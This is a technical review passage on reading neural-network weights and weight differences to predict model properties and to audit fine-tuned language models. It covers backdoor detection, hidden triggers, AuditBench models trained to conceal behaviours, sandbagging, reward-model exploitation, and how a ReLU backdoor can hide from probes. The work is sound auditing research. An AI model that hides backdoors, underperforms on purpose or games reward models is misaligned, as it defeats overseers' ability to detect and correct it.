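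Only the reader is "universal", because every new model and layer needs a new adapter. The default adapter has about 241 million parameters, so a separate adapter for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers would take about 7.7 billion, nearly as many as Llama itself has. The target model also has to process the training texts, but only once, because the researchers store its activations. With stored activations, training a 4-billion-parameter reader on a 12-billion-parameter target took less than half as many GPU-hours per pass through the data as training the target to read its own activations.

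### Matched activations and unmatched weights

The successful cross-model readers depend on texts that link the two models. In the simplest case, one runs the same text through both models and records a pair of vectors, aᵢ and bᵢ, at each position. The translation map is the matrix M that makes the total error as small as possible:

Σᵢ ‖Maᵢ − bᵢ‖²

For the rotated two-token model, two pairs are enough to determine M. If (3, 0) corresponds to (0, 3), and (0, 4) to (−4, 0), then M must take every (a, b) to (−b, a). For vectors of 4,096 numbers, determining M takes at least 4,096 independent pairs. A few thousand words of text could supply that many. Separately trained models won't match exactly, so a reliable fit would take more text, which is easy to obtain.

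Such a map can lose information that matters for auditing, because it keeps only the information in aᵢ that helps predict bᵢ. If the target has a secret that the reader's model lacks, the reader's model may have no activations corresponding to it, and preserving the secret would then not improve the fit. The cross-model tests above covered general facts or the content of the input text. None of them repeated the Taboo test, in which the reader has to find a word that the target is hiding.

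The number in row 203, column 17 of one weight file has no known counterpart in the file of an unrelated model. Training more models produces more files but doesn't show which parts correspond. Relabeling a file creates a copy that can be matched to the original, but these pairs show only the same model in different coordinates. Weight-CLIP pairs models with datasets, which gives one match for a whole model, whereas running the same text through two models gives one for every token.

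The success of vec2vec shows that translation is possible without pairs. It had a million vectors from each model and could compare the overall shapes of the two collections. A layer of weights is also a collection of vectors, one for each hidden unit. Weight matching already tries to align such collections without data, with mixed results. So far, the evidence for unpaired matching is better for embeddings than for the weights of large models.

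Some weights also correspond naturally across models. The first matrix of a language model has a row for each token, so two models whose vocabularies both include "Paris" have corresponding rows for it. Moschella and colleagues compared word vectors, which were learned weights of this kind. In principle, thousands of shared tokens could help align the two models' residual streams where they begin. One could then try to match hidden units by the weights that connect them to the stream.

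Anyone who has both models' weights can usually run both models. If their activations a and b on the same text are related by an invertible matrix M, with b = Ma, then a matrix W that reads the first model's residual stream becomes WM⁻¹ in the second model's coordinates, because WM⁻¹b = Wa. The shortage of matched data is therefore mainly a problem for readers that receive only weight files. An auditor could run ordinary text through both models to align their coordinates, then search the translated weights for behaviours that the text never triggered.

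## Making a weight reader ignore arbitrary coordinates

If someone reorders the hidden units of a network, a reader that takes the weight file literally will treat the result as a different network. Researchers in *weight-space learning*, Han and colleagues' term in their survey for training models on other models' weights, can address this problem in several ways. They can rewrite the weights in a standard form, build readers whose answers cannot depend on the order of the units, train the reader on randomly transformed copies of the weights, or replace the weights with the network's responses to chosen inputs.

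### One adapter, endlessly many files

Only the product of a LoRA adapter's two thin matrices, B and A, affects the model. For any invertible matrix G,

BA = (BG⁻¹)(GA)

so the pair (BG⁻¹, GA) describes the same weight difference as (B, A). Here is a small case in which G has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1):

| | Rows of the first matrix | Rows of the second matrix | Rows of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
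| Original | (3, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 2) | (3, 0), (0, 2) |
| Rewritten with G | (3, −3), (0, 1) | (1, 2), (0, 2) | (3, 0), (0, 2) |

At rank 16, G has 256 entries that can take almost any values, and each matrix that the adapter modifies has its own G.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity with a singular value decomposition, which writes the product as a sum of simple pieces:

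BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input points along v, multiplies this by a strength σ, and adds that amount along u. All the directions have length 1, the u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. In the example, the strengths are 3 and 2, and the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both files give these pieces because they have the same product.

Forming the full product would be wasteful, since it may have millions of entries. W2T first applies a QR decomposition, which splits a thin matrix into perpendicular columns of length 1 and a small square matrix. With B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A,

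BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

At rank 16, the matrix in brackets is only 16 by 16. It has the same strengths as the full product, and multiplying its directions by Q_B and Q_A gives the full product's directions. In a timing test, this method took 0.78 milliseconds, while decomposing the product directly took 73.

The u's and v's are not quite unique, because reversing both u and v leaves σuvᵀ unchanged. Equal strengths allow more choices. If both strengths in the example were 2, any two perpendicular directions could serve as the u's, with the same two as the v's. W2T sorts the pieces by strength and uses fixed rules to make the remaining choices, so two files for the same adapter agree up to rounding error. Two slightly different adapters may still get quite different standard forms, because a small change can reorder two nearly equal strengths or rotate their directions.

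### What W2T predicts

W2T turns each piece into a token, adds information about which layer and matrix it came from, and feeds the tokens to a transformer. The tests use adapters for Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator, and Llama-3.2-3B. The comparison methods include GLNet, which by design gives the same output for every factorization, and several networks that read the raw factors B and A.

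| What the reader predicts | Measure | Best result from raw factors | GLNet | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 facial attributes of the person an adapter depicts | AUROC | 60.7 | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| 312 traits of the bird in an adapter's one training photo | AUROC | 50.4 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| 28 emotions in an adapter's one training text | AUROC | 51.8 | 47.8 | 61.3 |
| An adapter's accuracy on science questions | Rank correlation | 75.4 | 94.2 | 95.4 |
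| Which adapters trained for the same task | NDCG | 35.7 | 44.0 | 65.7 |

AUROC is the percent chance that the reader ranks an adapter with the attribute above one without it, so guessing scores 50. NDCG is higher when the right adapters are nearer the top of a list of ten, and a perfect score is 100.

On faces, GLNet and W2T score almost equally and far above the other methods, so removing the ambiguity seems to matter more than how one removes it. When Han and colleagues fed W2T the raw factors instead, its results on faces fell close to those of the raw-factor readers. Every method scores low on emotion, perhaps because each adapter was trained on a single short text. The accuracy scores are high, but the reader may partly be using the size of an update to estimate how hard the adapter was trained, since learning rates in that collection varied by a factor of 60.

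For retrieval, the reader had to find adapters for other tasks after being trained only to predict accuracy on science questions. It did well on three of the four tasks. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, comparing the raw weights directly worked better than using the reader (33.4 against 25.0).

The directions u and v are still written in the base model's coordinates. If someone rotated the base model and converted its adapters to match, every u and v that refers to the residual stream would change, and W2T could not undo this. A reader trained on adapters for Stable Diffusion v1.4 did almost as well on adapters for v1.5 as one trained on them, but Han and colleagues describe these as nearby base models, so this result isn't evidence of how well a reader would transfer to another developer's base model.

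### Readers that ignore the order of units

For the hidden units of a whole network, a standard form is harder to choose. One could sort the units by the size of their incoming weights, but a little more training might swap two neighbours in the list. Most researchers instead design the reader so that order can't affect its answer. The two-unit network from an earlier section,

f(x) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

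has one unit with weights (2, −1, 3) and one with (1, 1, −1). A reader can compute the same function of each triple and add up the results. If the function multiplies the first weight by the last, the total is 6 − 1 = 5 in either order.

Averages and other simple statistics of a layer's weights also don't depend on the order of the weights. In 2020 Unterthiner and colleagues used them to predict the test accuracy of small image classifiers, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be perfect). According to *ModelLens* (2026), the method transferred to unseen datasets and architectures. Predicting accuracy from weights has since become a routine benchmark, with weight statistics as a baseline.

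Layer statistics discard which unit connects to which. A *graph metanetwork* keeps this information by treating the network as a graph, with a node for each unit and an edge for each weight. Each node collects messages along its edges and adds them up, and after several rounds the reader combines all the nodes into a prediction. If the task is to edit a network, the reader instead returns one result per unit, and reordering the input units reorders the results in the same way, a property called *equivariance*.

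The memory a reader needs grows with the number of weights. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) represent an image transformer with about 21 million parameters as a graph of 46,951 nodes and 19.8 million edges. A reader that ran more than one round of messages on this graph did not fit on a GPU with 64 GB of memory. They therefore run a single round on the full graph and then merge each layer into one node, which leaves 88 nodes and 123 edges for the remaining rounds.

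In *Interfaces and Modules*, Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) use one graph node for each set of coordinates that must be reordered together. All layers share the residual stream, so in many transformers the whole stream becomes one node. A transformer with 85 million parameters has 301 nodes instead of about 84,000. Their software derives these sets from the network's code, which avoids the kind of error they found in an earlier graph design for attention. That design allowed some reorderings that change the network's function and excluded some that don't.

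These sets cover only reorderings, so rotating the residual stream or making a continuous change to the coordinates inside an attention head can still change the reader's output.

A weight reader that ignores the order of units loses little expressive power, at least in theory. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *Expressive power of weight-space networks*, prove that the leading designs are equally expressive. These designs can approximate any function that respects the reordering symmetry, provided that no two units in a layer have the same bias (a constant added to a unit's input). Trained biases almost never coincide exactly, but the gated layers of Llama 3 have no biases, so the proof as stated does not apply to them.

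Kalogeropoulos and colleagues compared these readers on 8,000 checkpoints of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. They scored how well each reader ranked the checkpoints by accuracy with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Layer statistics scored 0.84, and graph metanetworks scored 0.90 with or without merging. With a tenth of the training data, statistics scored 0.68, and graph metanetworks scored 0.74 without merging and up to 0.86 with it. On the 21-million-parameter transformers, statistics (0.88) beat graph metanetworks without merging (0.80), but graph metanetworks with merging scored up to 0.94.

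They also tested for backdoors, with 200 ResNet-18 models for each of three known attacks. The ordinary graph reader detected one attack well but was close to guessing on the other two, with AUROCs of 45 and 55. Layer statistics gave AUROCs of about 99 or higher on all three, and the best merged reader was almost perfect. Every reader was trained on the same attack it was tested on, with the same architecture and image dataset. These attacks evidently leave a strong statistical trace in the weights, but detecting an unfamiliar backdoor, or working out what triggers it, would be much harder.

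### Training on reordered copies

An ordinary transformer can learn to ignore order if its training set contains enough reordered copies with the same labels. Atkinson trained 60,000 image classifiers, each to recognize one of 1,000 kinds of object, and trained a 400-million-parameter reader to name that kind from the classifier's retrained weights. Without reordered copies, the correct kind was among the reader's ten best guesses 47% of the time. Adding up to 400 copies of each original raised this to 86.2%.

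The reader did worse on classifiers that recognized two kinds of object. Its ten best guesses included at least one of the two in 56% of cases, but both in only 8.1%. In another test, Atkinson shuffled units without moving their associated weights, which ruins a classifier but barely changes its weight statistics. If the reader had learned what the classifiers compute, its accuracy should have dropped to chance. Shuffling one layer lowered its accuracy, and shuffling more layers lowered it further, but after one layer it was still much better than chance, so the reader had relied partly on weight statistics.

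The method needs no special architecture, but it doesn't guarantee that the reader will ignore irrelevant changes to the weights, and it requires knowing which changes are irrelevant. Horwitz (2025) notes that researchers are still identifying the incidental factors that should vary across such copies.

*WeightCLIP* (Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues, 2026) also handles symmetries by training on transformed copies of the weights. It trains one encoder for weights and another for samples of image datasets, and places each model close to its own training data in a shared space. A simple comparison of a small classifier with its neighbours in this space identified its training dataset 98% of the time. With an encoder trained only to compress and reconstruct the weights, the figure was 77%, so much of this information was easy to recover without pairing models with datasets.

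Given a dataset that its encoders had trained on, WeightCLIP ranked a matching model first 95% of the time. It did worse on new datasets, where the ResNet-18 models it chose averaged 26.3% accuracy before any further training, about the same as the 25.8% from an older retrieval method. But its choices were better starting points for training, reaching 55.6% after one pass through the new data, compared with 43.2% for the older method's.

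### Probing the network with chosen inputs

The most general way to avoid arbitrary coordinates is to run the network f on a set of inputs, called *probes*, and give the reader the outputs f(p₁), f(p₂), … instead of the weights. A symmetry by definition leaves f unchanged, so this works even for symmetries that nobody has discovered. The probes are trained together with the reader to make the outputs informative, so they don't have to look like real data. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz et al., 2024) introduces ProbeGen, which produces all the probes with one shared generator and takes between 30 and 1,000 times less computation than other leading methods.

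In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) also record the hidden activations. These depend on the order of the units, but an order-blind summary can now handle each layer's order separately. Their reader, HiddenProbe, reached a τ of 0.965 on a standard collection of image classifiers, compared with 0.957 for ProbeGen and 0.941 for the best weight reader they list. HiddenProbe's lead over the best weight reader was larger in a collection with varying architectures, where HiddenProbe scored 0.940, ProbeGen 0.932 and the best weight reader 0.885.

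Some methods instead probe a single weight matrix X by multiplying it by a learned vector u. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) recommends probing because it still works when a network's units are reordered. For a single matrix, this is true only of the output units, where reordering X's rows reorders the responses Xu in the same way. If X has the row (2, −1) and u is (1, 0), the response is 2, but swapping the two inputs changes the row to (−1, 2) and the response to −1. A fixed u therefore assumes that the input coordinates mean the same thing in every model, as they usually do in models with a common base.

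Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for a network with q parameters and smooth (strictly, analytic) activation functions, the responses to almost any 2q + 1 probes determine the whole function. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 16 billion probes. Recording the hidden activations as well greatly reduces this number. In a simple layered network, if the widest layer has n units, n + 1 probes are almost always enough, because each layer's inputs and outputs are then known and its weights can be found by solving linear equations.

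No finite set of probes is enough for ReLU networks. Suppose the probes are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The network

f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.45) + ReLU(x − 0.5)

outputs 0 on all of them, but 0.05 at x = 0.45. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 would raise this to 50 without changing any of the responses. A backdoor can hide from probes in the same way. Smooth networks are not much safer in practice, because they can imitate this bump so closely that the differences at the probes disappear in rounding error. A reader that relies on outputs alone therefore gives up the weights' coverage of untried inputs.

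### How much the test models have in common

The remedies matter most when a weight reader is applied to models unlike those it was trained on, but many of the tests use models that differ little from the training models.

| Study | Architecture | Starting weights | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues (W2T) | Same | Same base model, or a close relative | Similar, with varied settings |
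| Grävinghoff and colleagues | Same, with adapters of rank 1 or 2 | Same base model | Same |
| Atkinson | Same | Same early layers | Same |
| Asefaw and colleagues | Same | Separate training runs | Similar, on different datasets |
| Kalogeropoulos and colleagues | Same in most tests | Separate training runs | Varied settings |
| Sarangi and colleagues | Mixed in one test | Separate training runs | Same dataset within each test |

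The second row refers to *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026), which trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on adapters that each make an image generator draw one synthetic face. Adding random noise to the raw weights destroyed the faces, but adding a comparable amount to the compressed form left them recognizable. One autoencoder could also handle adapters of both ranks, with some loss of quality. All the adapters modify the same frozen model. The full collection has about 65,000 adapters but only 9,256 different faces, so near-duplicates of a training adapter can appear in the test set.

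In a few tests, weight readers have worked on architectures absent from their training, at least for predicting a model's performance or recognizing a scene stored in its weights. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained on image transformers of various sizes and tested on new designs in the same size range. Merging gave a τ of 0.86, against 0.80 for layer statistics and 0.58 for the ordinary graph reader. Kozyra and Bronstein built a collection of 1,200 transformers with 100 architectures, and their reader ranked models within unseen architectures, including larger ones, better than the alternatives did. Ballerini and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Representation Learning on Diverse NeRF Architectures*, trained one reader on several kinds of network that store a three-dimensional scene, and it also worked on some kinds it had not been trained on.

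Comparing the methods is difficult because researchers choose different baselines. On one common benchmark, the reader has to recognize a handwritten digit from the weights of a small network that stores its image. Kozyra and Bronstein report 98.2% accuracy, with 97.3% for the best earlier method in their comparison, but Sarangi and colleagues list ProbeGen, from 2024, at 98.4%. An older method called NG-T has 97.3% in one comparison and 92.4% in the other, presumably for different versions. Grävinghoff and colleagues cite a NeurIPS 2026 position paper by Ettling and colleagues with the title *Weight Space Learning Needs to Unify Benchmarking!*

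### Matching notation without matching meaning

Removing arbitrary coordinates makes equivalent files look alike, but it doesn't reveal what any part of them represents. For example, the strongest component of an adapter might have σ = 3 and some particular u and v, but you can't tell from those numbers alone that v detects French text or that u makes answers more formal. A weight reader can learn such facts from labelled examples if they stay the same across models, which a common base model largely ensures.

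Grävinghoff and colleagues used labels to find a direction for baldness in an autoencoder's compressed form of the face adapters. Moving an adapter along it made the generated person gradually lose their hair and left the rest of the face mostly unchanged. The same procedure worked on the raw weights. Because every adapter changed the same base model in the same way, one direction could have a consistent meaning across thousands of them. The adapters also had rank 1, so G was a single number. This may be why the raw factors caused so little trouble here and so much in the W2T tests, where the rank was 8.

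Putting the adapters of two unrelated base models in standard form would not give them a shared direction for baldness, because the standard form doesn't match one model's coordinates to the other's. Order-blind readers of whole networks are somewhat better placed, because a network's inputs and outputs often have a known meaning, such as a particular pixel or token, and the reader could in principle work inwards from them. A reader can predict accuracy without doing this, as the success of simple statistics shows.

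Models also differ in what they learned, and a standard form doesn't remove those differences. Two modular-addition networks that use different frequencies would have different weights even in a perfect standard form, so a weight reader would have to learn from examples that both perform modular addition.

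## Reading weight differences from one base model

The face adapters could share a direction for baldness because they all modified the same image generator. Researchers can use the same advantage with language models by fine-tuning thousands of copies of one base model. They choose the training material for each copy, so they know the correct answer for each weight difference. They train a reader on most of these differences and test it on the rest.

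### What the base model contributes

In the two-token model from earlier sections, French text pushes the residual stream along (1, 0), the score of "le" is 2a + b, and the score of "the" is −a + b. Suppose fine-tuning adds a single piece uvᵀ to a layer, which reads along v = (0, 1) and writes along u = (1, 0). Ignoring normalisation, when the stream is (1, 2), this piece adds (2, 0) to it, which raises the score of "le" by 4 and lowers the score of "the" by 2. Anyone who knows the base model can interpret this change, because u is the French direction. Fine-tuning has made the model favour French words whenever the stream points along v.

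In the copy of this model rotated a quarter-turn, the same change would have u = (0, 1) and v = (−1, 0). In an unrelated model, (1, 0) might have nothing to do with French. When weight differences share a base model, a reader can learn one set of meanings and apply it to all of them.

This requires fine-tuning to leave the base model's directions where they were. Short fine-tuning mostly does so, because each step makes a small change that reduces the error on the new data, and relabelling or rotating the coordinates would not reduce it. Sweeney's comparison of base models with their descendants supports this, since at least 96.2% of the residual coordinates kept their positions. The argument weakens with longer training. In the extreme case, the base is a network with random weights, which has no French direction yet, and the weight difference contains almost everything the model has learned.

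The simplest reading method passes each u through the base model's final matrix to see which words score highest. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried this on three adapters for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first for some combination of layer, direction and sign. With so many combinations, a match is weak evidence, and the words did not distinguish one adapter from another. Looking at one layer at a time can also mislead. When one adapter's changes were kept only in layers 9 to 18, the model still won 83% of its games, compared with 90% for the full adapter, but its score for following a learned rule fell from 90% to 52%.

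*Watch the Weights* also uses the strongest directions of a weight difference to monitor and control fine-tuned models, without data resembling the unknown training set. A trained reader can learn what many directions mean in combination.

### Models that describe their own fine-tuning

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* introduced a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. It starts with a base model M and many weight differences Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, each with a known answer yᵢ to a question q. A single extra LoRA adapter, A, has to work with all of them. Training adjusts A to lower the average of

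−log p(yᵢ | q; M + Δᵢ + A)

which is the loss on the correct answer when the fine-tuned model runs with A attached. M and Δᵢ stay fixed. To interpret a new fine-tuned model, one attaches A and asks the question.

For the main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which trained the model to bring up one topic, such as basketball. The model did this only when a message began with the right code, for instance an "SEP code" starting with 432. They trained A on 4,660 of these adapters and kept 100 for testing, and a language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Qwen3-4B with A attached averaged 4.76 without being given the code. Asked directly without A, it averaged 1.21, and guesses based on its replies to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. The score stayed at 4.58 or above when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger that was not in the training set.

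The skill did not transfer to a different kind of fine-tuning. In a second collection, each weight difference came from fine-tuning on 100 invented news stories about one event, and A had to state the headline. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B.

| | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| A trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| A trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter, direct question | 1.21 | 1.00 |

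The method could not recover triggers either. When Goel and colleagues trained A to name the three-digit code instead of the topic, it was right in 0 of 100 cases on each of five models. They compare the task to a program that prints "yes" only if the input's hash (a value computed from the input that is very hard to reverse) matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it may print "yes", but finding the input that makes it do so is much harder. Similarly, to name the topic, A may only have to set off a version of the hidden behaviour and name what comes up, but to name the trigger it would have to work backwards from the trigger detector to the code. Goel and colleagues call this explanation partly speculative.

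No network in this design takes weights as input. A works with the activations that the fine-tuned weights produce, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether it mainly interprets weights or activations, so their results don't cleanly test weight reading. The method still avoids the main drawback of ordinary activation readers, which is that someone has to find an input that triggers the behaviour.

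### Wider training

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, scaled this design up to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and trained on several kinds of behaviour, including backdoors, harmful roles, odd habits that rarely appeared, and hidden rules such as always choosing the cheapest house. A second training stage, direct preference optimization, rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

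Model size made the largest difference. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct descriptions of unseen behaviours rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. Training on seven categories of behaviour instead of one also raised the share for Qwen3-14B, from 20.5% to 64.4%. On models that other researchers had made in different ways, however, the share levelled off at about 10% after five categories.

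Some tests involved behaviours quite unlike those the adapter was trained on. Nine models had learned to answer encrypted harmful requests with encrypted replies while behaving normally on plain text. When another language model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses, the guesses included the loss of refusals in 57.8% of runs, but the answers never mentioned a cipher. A different model had learned dozens of habits that exploited flaws in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. With the adapter, it described 16 of 52, compared with 2 before, but it never identified their common aim. Ten earlier detection methods had failed on two models that deliberately underperformed. With the adapter, 33.0% of answers from these models described some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for models without it, but none identified the exact behaviour.

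Very small adapters also worked. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, and adding one constant vector to the residual stream more than doubled the no-adapter rate. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mostly brings out information that the fine-tuned model already has in accessible form. If so, much of the difficulty of reading the weights disappears once the model runs them.

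Running the fine-tuned model could have caused a problem that Bersia and Gaintseva found with activation readers, which rarely recovered a hidden word when they started from the model that was hiding it. Introspection adapters mostly avoid this because they are trained across hundreds of models with different behaviours, so no single behaviour is shared by all of them. To test the case where one is shared, Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on starting models that already had a hidden behaviour. The adapters could still describe these behaviours correctly, but less often, at 8% to 10% compared with 22% to 26% when the same behaviours were added after the adapter was trained.

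### Averaging fine-tuned models to make new ones

Thousands of labelled models are still a small dataset. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an adapter of this kind could memorise its training models within 300 steps, after which its results on unfamiliar models slightly worsened. They made extra examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models:

λ(M + Δ₁) + (1 − λ)(M + Δ₂) = M + λΔ₁ + (1 − λ)Δ₂

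If Δ₁ makes a model a fan of Star Wars and Δ₂ makes it a fan of basketball, a model built from their average usually shows some of each interest, and its description combines the two. Averaging takes almost no compute because it needs no new fine-tuning. It depends on the common base, since averaging models with unrelated coordinates usually gives a useless result.

One test used models fine-tuned on 987 language tasks, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi. The table gives average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, for Gemma 3 1B when the adapters used in training and testing had the same rank and when they had different ranks.

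| Rank in training | Rank in testing | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.95 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 64 | 3.89 | 4.19 |
| 64 | 1 | 4.53 | 4.78 |
| 64 | 64 | 4.60 | 4.84 |

Averaging helped by about the same amount whether or not the ranks matched, and a high rank in training helped even more. Boëlle and colleagues also varied the test models' learning rate and number of passes through the data. As they added training models, the version with averaging improved faster and its performance fell less under these changes. On a set of models trained to conceal their behaviour, it gave correct descriptions 4.7 percentage points more often. The language-task test was easier than it looks because the description of every test task also appeared in training, so the adapter only had to recognise a known task in new weights rather than describe an unfamiliar one.

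### Turning a weight difference into tokens

LoRAcles take weights as input and never run the fine-tuned model. The model card *LoRAcle* explains the procedure for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 48 layers has 128 alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through eight of them.

The first step breaks each weight difference ΔW into the pieces σuvᵀ described in the previous section. For a matrix that reads from the residual stream, the reader needs v, the direction to which the change responds. One can find it from

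G = ΔWᵀΔW

whose leading eigenvectors are the v's and whose eigenvalues are the squared strengths σ². If ΔW has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 2), then G has the rows (9, 0) and (0, 4), and the two resulting vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 2). For a matrix that writes to the stream, ΔWΔWᵀ gives the u's in the same way.

Each layer contributes seven kinds of direction. Five are read by the query, key, value, gate and linear-branch matrices, and two are written by the attention output and the feed-forward output. The procedure keeps the 16 strongest of each, which gives

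16 ranks × 48 layers × 7 kinds = 5,376 tokens

Each token is a vector of 2,048 numbers, the width of the residual stream. So an adapter of any size becomes a list of residual-stream directions, the kind of input an Activation Oracle takes.

The experts need some care. Suppose one expert's change reads along (1, 0) with a positive sign and another's reads along it with a negative sign. Averaging the changes gives zero, but adding their G matrices preserves the direction, because the signs square away. According to the card, averaging first weakens the signal about 100-fold. Adding the G matrices also makes the order of the experts irrelevant, and the order of the hidden units too, since for any reordering P

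(PΔW)ᵀ(PΔW) = ΔWᵀPᵀPΔW = ΔWᵀΔW

However, the tokens leave out the other end of each piece. They show that a gate matrix now responds to v, but not which hidden units respond, so the reader can't directly trace what a layer reads to what it writes.

The reader is a copy of the base model with a trained LoRA adapter. It receives the tokens in its residual stream after the second layer, through the same length-matched addition that Activation Oracles use. This step discards each token's length, so only the token's place in the ranking shows how strong the corresponding piece was.

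### Evidence that LoRAcles use the weights

A model needs many labelled adapters to learn this code, and *LoRAcles* describes an easy way to make them. The researchers train each adapter on a few ordinary documents and then train the reader to answer questions about those documents. The published data has about 27,600 training adapters, each trained on 1 to 22 documents. Some questions ask only for the topic, with answers such as "Infrastructure repair and construction projects". Others ask for details, such as the marine life and cave features of the Angelfish Blue Hole, an underwater cave in the Bahamas.

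Questions like the last one reveal much of the answer, so a reader could sound informed without using the weights. The Qwen3-Coder version was therefore tested on the same questions with three sets of tokens, for 181 fine-tunes not used in its training. The last column converts the loss into an average probability for each token of the correct answer.

| Tokens the reader receives | Loss | Average probability |
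|---|---|---|
| The fine-tune's own | 1.80 | 17% |
| Random numbers | 2.49 | 8% |
| Another fine-tune's | 2.68 | 7% |

Tokens from another fine-tune raised the loss more than random tokens did, so the reader must be extracting content specific to each weight difference. If the tokens had no effect, all three losses would be the same, and if the reader detected only whether they came from a real adapter, the first and third would be the same. With random tokens the reader apparently makes a general prediction, but tokens from an adapter about aquariums lead it to predict an answer about aquariums.

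The comparison is weaker evidence of how well the reader answers freely. When researchers compute this loss, the reader sees the correct answer up to the current token, so an early mistake cannot affect its later predictions. The gap could also come largely from recognising topics, since the card's caveats suggest that the reader recovers topics best.

This ability can easily fail to develop, as it did in the first version of another reader, built for adapters of varying rank. ceselder, one of the project's developers, reports in *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* that this version never learned to use its tokens and scored 0% on hidden behaviours. The second version scaled the training adapters differently, so that each direction had a similar strength at every rank, and the gap between right and wrong tokens grew to 0.49. ceselder blames the first failure on token strengths that varied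 32-fold. But the reader normalises its tokens, so the scaling may have mattered for another reason, such as its effect on how well the adapters trained.

### Results on AuditBench

Anthropic's *AuditBench* is the closest thing to a common test for these methods. It has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as covert political loyalties, and each model was trained not to disclose its behaviour. The original set uses Llama 3.3 70B as its base model, and researchers have made versions for other base models.

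*LoRAcles* claims the best results so far on this benchmark, but the published figures use several different measures.

| Reader | Base model | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter, used by an auditing agent | Llama-3.3-70B | One of the agent's ten guesses is right | 59% |
| Best earlier method with access to internals, same agent | Llama-3.3-70B | One of the agent's ten guesses is right | 44% |
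| LoRAcle for varying ranks | Qwen3-14B | At least one of six answers is right | 48.2% |
| LoRAcle for varying ranks | Qwen3-14B | A single answer is right | 13.1% |
| Introspection adapter, first training stage only | Qwen3-14B | A single answer is right | 10.0% |

The third and fourth rows describe the same reader. Allowing six attempts raises its success rate from 13.1% to 48.2%, but an auditor who didn't know the behaviour would have five or six wrong answers to sort through. Looser reference descriptions also inflate the scores, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5 according to ceselder.

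The two designs look similar on single answers for the same base model. The first two rows give the fairest comparison between this approach and activation readers, because the agent and models were the same and the earlier methods included Activation Oracles. The introspection adapter did clearly better, but an auditing agent can also do well without such a tool. The best method that only prompted the model reached 53%.

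The highest LoRAcle figure comes from better training adapters. In *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k*, ceselder made nearly 11,000 adapters that each imitate the base model playing a persona. When the adapters learned from the persona's text, the reader found the hidden behaviour in at least one answer for 52.3% of models. When they learned to match the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens at each step, the figure rose to 72.8%. A weight reader evidently needs adapters that carry a clear and complete record of the behaviour. More adapters alone may not help, since the text-trained adapters gave a worse result with 11,000 personas than with 1,000 (59.4%).

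More adapters do help in other collections. *LoRAcles* reports smooth improvement up to 100,000 adapters for readers of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, though it suggests that going further may require changes to the method. A smaller experiment, *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, reports single-answer scores on AuditBench of 4.8%, 8.3%, 7.1%, 8.9% and 9.8% for 2,500, 5,000, 7,500, 10,000 and 25,000 adapters. Its description calls this series "cleanly monotonic" despite the dip at 7,500. Training also lasted longer with more adapters, so the gain isn't due to variety alone. On a set of 20 models with triggers, accuracy at naming the trigger fell from 15.0% to 6.2%, although this figure is noisy because the set is so small.

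Results also depend on how a model learned its hidden behaviour. Some AuditBench models learned theirs from synthetic documents about the behaviour, and others from transcripts of conversations that show it. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* keeps only the strongest component of each weight difference. This exposed the behaviour in 85% to 98% of cases for document-trained models but only 18% to 38% for transcript-trained ones, which was close to the baseline. ceselder's improved adapters also added more for document-trained models (21 percentage points) than for transcript-trained ones (5 points). Perhaps documents that state a behaviour leave a few strong directions in the weights, while conversations spread their effect over many weaker ones. Most real fine-tuning uses conversations, so the higher figures may overstate how well these methods would work in practice.

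### Invented behaviours, wrong names and full fine-tunes

Like Activation Oracles, these readers produce fluent answers whether or not they have detected anything. Shenoy and colleagues report a high rate of false positives. An introspection adapter attached to a model with none of the trained behaviours tends to describe behaviours from its own training set, and this problem is worst on the base model. The mix of training examples also affects what the adapter reports. In one comparison, adding harmless roles to the training set lowered the share of misaligned behaviours it described from 40.5% to 25.6%.

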